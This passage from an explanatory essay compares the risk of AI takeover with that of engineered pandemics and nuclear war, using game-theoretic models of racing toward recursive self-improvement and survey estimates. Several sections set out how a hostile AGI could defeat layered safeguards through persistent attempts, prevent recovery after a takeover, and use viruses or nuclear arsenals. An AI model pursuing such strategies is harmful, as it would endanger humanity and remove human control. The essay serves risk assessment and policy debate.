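About half of these proposals would be worth adopting even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. One proposal is to speed up government decisions, but the AI that helps officials keep up with an explosion could also contribute to the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse its power over AI research by slowing every company except a favored one.

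The choice between specialized and general safeguards depends on how likely an intelligence explosion is. Suppose one safeguard halves the risk of takeover if an explosion occurs and does nothing otherwise, while another cuts the risk by 30% either way. The earlier figures then give the following results.

| Chance of an explosion | No safeguard | Specialized safeguard | General safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
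| 50% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 8.75% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 4.55% |

The specialized safeguard is better if the chance of an explosion is above about 27%. Some specialized measures must also be ready before anyone knows whether they will be needed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They noted that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

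### Two parties deciding whether to start

Conitzer models that difficulty as a game. Two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1, and each process started does expected damage *r* to both parties. The table shows one party's payoff.

| | The other starts | The other holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| **You hold off** | −*r* | 0 |

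Whatever the other party does, starting changes your payoff by 1 − *r*. The result therefore depends on the size of the damage:

- If *r* is 1/4, both start and each gets 1/2, which is better than if neither had started.
- If *r* is 3/4, both still start, but each gets −1/2, when both could have had 0 by holding off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1.
- If *r* is 3/2, starting hurts you more than it helps, so both hold off even without an agreement.

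These results assume that the damage from the two processes adds up. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which either every such process ends in disaster or none does, so a second one adds no danger. If *r* is 3/2, you do better by holding off as long as the other party does too. But if the other party starts, you face the damage either way, so you get −1/2 by starting, which brings you the benefit, and −3/2 by holding off. Both parties can end up starting, although each would be better off if neither did.

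Conitzer compares this to two neighbors in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other has no reason not to. Neither would have chosen this, but they might drift into it if they were used to lighting small, harmless candles and then only large ones were available. AI companies may have formed a similar habit while their systems were less dangerous. Salib also suggests that AI development may have two stable outcomes, one in which everyone builds advanced AI and one in which nobody does.

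The combined risk again depends on whether the two processes would fail independently. If each has a 10% chance of disaster for separate reasons, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If both would fail because of the same undiscovered flaw in how people train AI, the chance stays at 10%. Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these extremes. Where the danger is mostly shared, reliable verification might be enough, because each party mainly needs to be confident that the other is holding off. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would also need penalties, because each party gains by starting even when it knows the other has held off.

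The model leaves out any benefit one party might get from the other's AI, and it assumes that both parties suffer equally and agree about *r*. The last assumption may matter most in practice. If one government thinks *r* is 1/4 and another thinks it is 3/2, the first will start regardless of what the second does. It will also see no reason to accept a mutual ban, because by its estimate it would be better off if both started. Verification cannot solve that problem, but shared evidence about the danger might.

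## Compare the risk with that from other technologies

Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and they must also rank it against older dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Many people who study threats to humanity's survival rank hostile AGI first. Whether it belongs first depends on which outcome they are ranking, and sometimes on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

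### Why AI often comes first

Unlike a virus, which mutates blindly, an AGI could adapt to defenses deliberately. For example, it could study a vaccine program and look for gaps in it. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares guessing how a superintelligence would attack with guessing how Garry Kasparov would beat you at chess, where you could predict that he would win but not which moves he would make.

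Defenses that work against accidents may fail against an opponent that keeps trying. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten. An accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three, but an opponent that makes 100 separate attempts has about a 10% chance. This depends more on persistence than brilliance, so an AI could do it without an intelligence explosion, although an explosion would leave people less time to close each gap. Generals and terrorists also adapt, so this difference separates AI more clearly from accidents than from war or terrorism.

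An AGI could also prevent recovery. The survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic could start rebuilding, but an AGI that had taken control would have reason to stop people from regaining it. It could do this with roughly human ability if it held enough weapons and industry. An intelligence explosion would make that easier, since a superintelligence could do without human workers sooner. But this difference is partly a matter of definition, because a takeover is defined as permanent, while most nuclear wars and pandemics would not be. Comparing "AI takeover" with "nuclear war" therefore sets the worst outcome of one technology against every outcome of another.

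Finally, an AGI could use the other dangerous technologies. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions new viruses, attacks on infrastructure and hijacked nuclear arsenals. This reason depends least on an intelligence explosion, because an AGI of human ability could in principle build any weapon that human experts can. It also means that the risks overlap. If a hostile AGI's best weapon is a virus, air filters in public buildings, or sequencing that detects new pathogens in wastewater, would protect people from AGI as well as from terrorists.

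### The published estimates

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the best guesses of participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008. AI and weapons made by molecular nanotechnology tied for the highest median estimate, a 5% chance each of causing human extinction before 2100.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord gave his own estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He put unaligned AI at 1 in 10, pandemics at 1 in 30 (nearly all of it from engineered ones), and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, he judged that the climate risk had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, while the news on pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers because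 he had rounded the old ones heavily and no risk had changed enough to alter them.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They argued in teams for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. In a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

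*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. For the version of the question in the table below, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Researchers' answers about AI alone cannot establish how its risk ranks against that of other technologies, although the survey is often quoted to support ranking AI first.

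The newest panel estimates date from May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical work. The rapid scenario could happen without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion could follow the slow one, so the two scenarios do not correspond to "explosion" and "no explosion".

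| Date and respondents | Outcome and time span | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, conference participants | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 2020, Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 2022, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| 2022, superforecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 4% |
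| 2022, AI experts | The same | 12% | No figure | No figure |
| 2023, AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2026, experts, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% | No figure | No figure |
| 2026, experts, rapid AI progress | The same | 10% | No figure | No figure |

Some insiders give much higher figures over much shorter periods. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios.

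The superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Their extinction estimate is 18% of their catastrophe estimate for AI, 2% for nuclear war and about 1% for engineered pandemics. The 2008 conference participants answered similarly, giving AI a 5% chance of killing a billion people and 5% of killing everyone, compared with 10% and 1% for nuclear war. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the gap is large. In these surveys, AI ranks first as an extinction risk mainly because respondents thought an AI disaster would be harder to survive than other disasters, rather than more likely.

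### How the question changes the ranking

The ranking depends on the time span as well as the death toll. The superforecasters rated nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030 (0.001% versus 0.0001%), but AI three times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2050 (0.03% versus 0.01%). They made these forecasts before ChatGPT was released, and anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate would rank AI first for the coming decade as well.

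Counting only extinction leaves out AI takeovers that people survive. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of taking over and would leave people alive in four out of five takeovers. The risk of extinction from AI is then 2%, which is lower than a 3% risk of a pandemic that kills everyone. If lasting loss of control also counts, the risk from AI is 10%, which is higher than the risk from the pandemic.

The ranking can also depend on how an assessor classifies misuse. Suppose there is a 3% chance of catastrophe from an AGI acting on its own, a 2% chance from people who use AI to design a virus, and a 2% chance from engineered viruses made without AI. If the assessor counts the second case as an AI risk, the totals are 5% for AI and 2% for pandemics. Counting it as a pandemic risk gives 3% for AI and 4% for pandemics, and the AI figure then covers only hostile AGI.

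The experts on the 2026 panel disagreed about this too. Some argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. The median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. A 67% share would make AI the largest single risk, but a 30% share might not, because another danger could have a larger one.

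### Where AI stops ranking first

Ord's 3.3% estimate for engineered pandemics is a benchmark for the risk of takeover without an intelligence explosion. The table gives the total chance of takeover, still assuming a 20% chance if an explosion happens. Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, so the table counts every takeover as one.

| Chance of takeover without an explosion | Explosion impossible | 5% chance of an explosion | 10% chance | 50% chance |
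|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 12.5% |

AI ranks first if its total risk is above 3.3%. If an intelligence explosion is impossible, the chance of takeover without one must be above 3.3%. The invented split of Carlsmith's estimate put that chance at 4.9%, which would keep AI narrowly in first place, but half that figure would put it second. If an explosion has a 10% chance, a chance of about 1.5% for takeover without one is enough. If an explosion has more than a 17% chance, AI ranks first even if takeover is impossible without one.

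A narrow lead means little, because Ord's rounding could easily hide a difference of that size. The estimate for engineered pandemics is also uncertain. The superforecasters gave them only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, and by that standard AI would rank first in nearly every case. An intelligence explosion would probably speed up biotechnology along with everything else, so anyone who rules one out should lower their estimate for engineered pandemics as well as the one for AI.

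### The case for pandemics and nuclear war

The case for worrying about engineered pandemics doesn't depend on a new kind of mind or a theory of machines' goals. Viruses copy themselves, and some people have wanted to cause mass death. Ord worries about research that makes pathogens deadlier or more transmissible, and he thinks the record of laboratory escapes is worse than people realize. By his count, Covid killed more than 25 million people, and he says credible investigations are about evenly split on whether it came from a laboratory. Governments then spent disappointingly little preparing for the next pandemic. Language models may also increase the number of people who could make a pathogen.

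The best reply is that it would be very hard for a pandemic to kill everyone. Some people live in very remote places, companies produced several Covid vaccines within a year, and a virus cannot plan a new way to reach the survivors. Remote communities would also be hard for an AI to reach, as some of the tournament's forecasters argued, but an AI that controlled the rest of the world could wait, or leave them alone and still keep humanity from recovering. The reply is much weaker for a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people, and ranking engineered pandemics above hostile AGI is quite reasonable if AI progress is slow.

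The case for worrying about nuclear war is even simpler. The weapons exist, the United States used two in 1945, and today's arsenals could kill enormous numbers of people at any time. Ord raised his assessment of the danger because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States, and the loss of a donor that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. However, he knows of no scientific account of how a war with today's arsenals would cause extinction, though larger arsenals could change that.

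The superforecasters rated nuclear war a likelier catastrophe than AI, but that ranking may also be out of date. After the tournament, 78 of them estimated the risk assuming AGI would arrive by 2070, and their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. AGI by 2070 now looks very likely, so the 1% better reflects what they believed about the danger. If their 2.13% for an AI catastrophe rose by the same factor, it would be about 9%, more than twice their figure for nuclear war. Nobody asked them for that estimate, so the 9% is a guess, but it is close to the 10% that experts gave in 2026 assuming rapid progress.

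### How far to trust the numbers

Nuclear weapons and pandemics have killed people on a vast scale, and hostile AGI has not. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that nobody has observed any of the steps that the catastrophe requires, and that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Part of this argument is out of date, because El Louadi saw no sign in November 2025 that AI was speeding up its own development, and METR has since estimated that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. The lack of any AI catastrophe is still a good reason to trust risk estimates for nuclear war more than those for hostile AGI. But it helps much less with estimates of extinction risk, because no technology has ever caused human extinction, and nobody would be alive to record it if one had.

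Forecasters' record on smaller questions gives little reason to trust either experts or superforecasters more about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, and found no clear relationship between accuracy and views on long-term risk. The experts came closer on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but they gave it only an 8.6% chance, compared with the superforecasters' 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

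Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median in the 40–60% range, whereas the AI researchers' median on nearly the same question was 5%. In a later structured debate among 22 people, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the concerned group put existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the skeptical group at 0.12%. A panel with equal numbers of each would average about 10%. If only one member in ten were concerned, the average would be 2.1%, below Ord's figure for engineered pandemics.

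Selection would distort the ranking less if worried people gave proportionally higher figures for every risk. Forecasters who were more worried about AI did tend to be more worried about biological risks and nuclear war. But according to a comment on the tournament's results, which quotes its report, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously. Since the two groups differed most on AI, recruiting more people from such circles probably raises AI's rank as well as the risk estimates.

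Estimates that people have copied from one another can also look like independent evidence. Ord worked at the institute that ran the 2008 survey, and if ten readers of his book repeat his 1 in 10, that is still one estimate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question that had been put to AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the same share of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating published estimates, so an assessor who asks several chatbots may not be getting any new evidence.

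However, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the tournament hardly moved either side toward the other. The two sides therefore probably did not copy each other's forecasts, though participants may have copied others on their own side. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which may have made their own forecasts seem less unusual to them.

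The format of a question can affect estimates more than the arguments do. Another comment on the tournament describes a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. Specialists are probably less susceptible, but nobody in that discussion knew by how much. If the format shifts the estimates for all the risks in the same direction, their ranking may be more reliable than the percentages.
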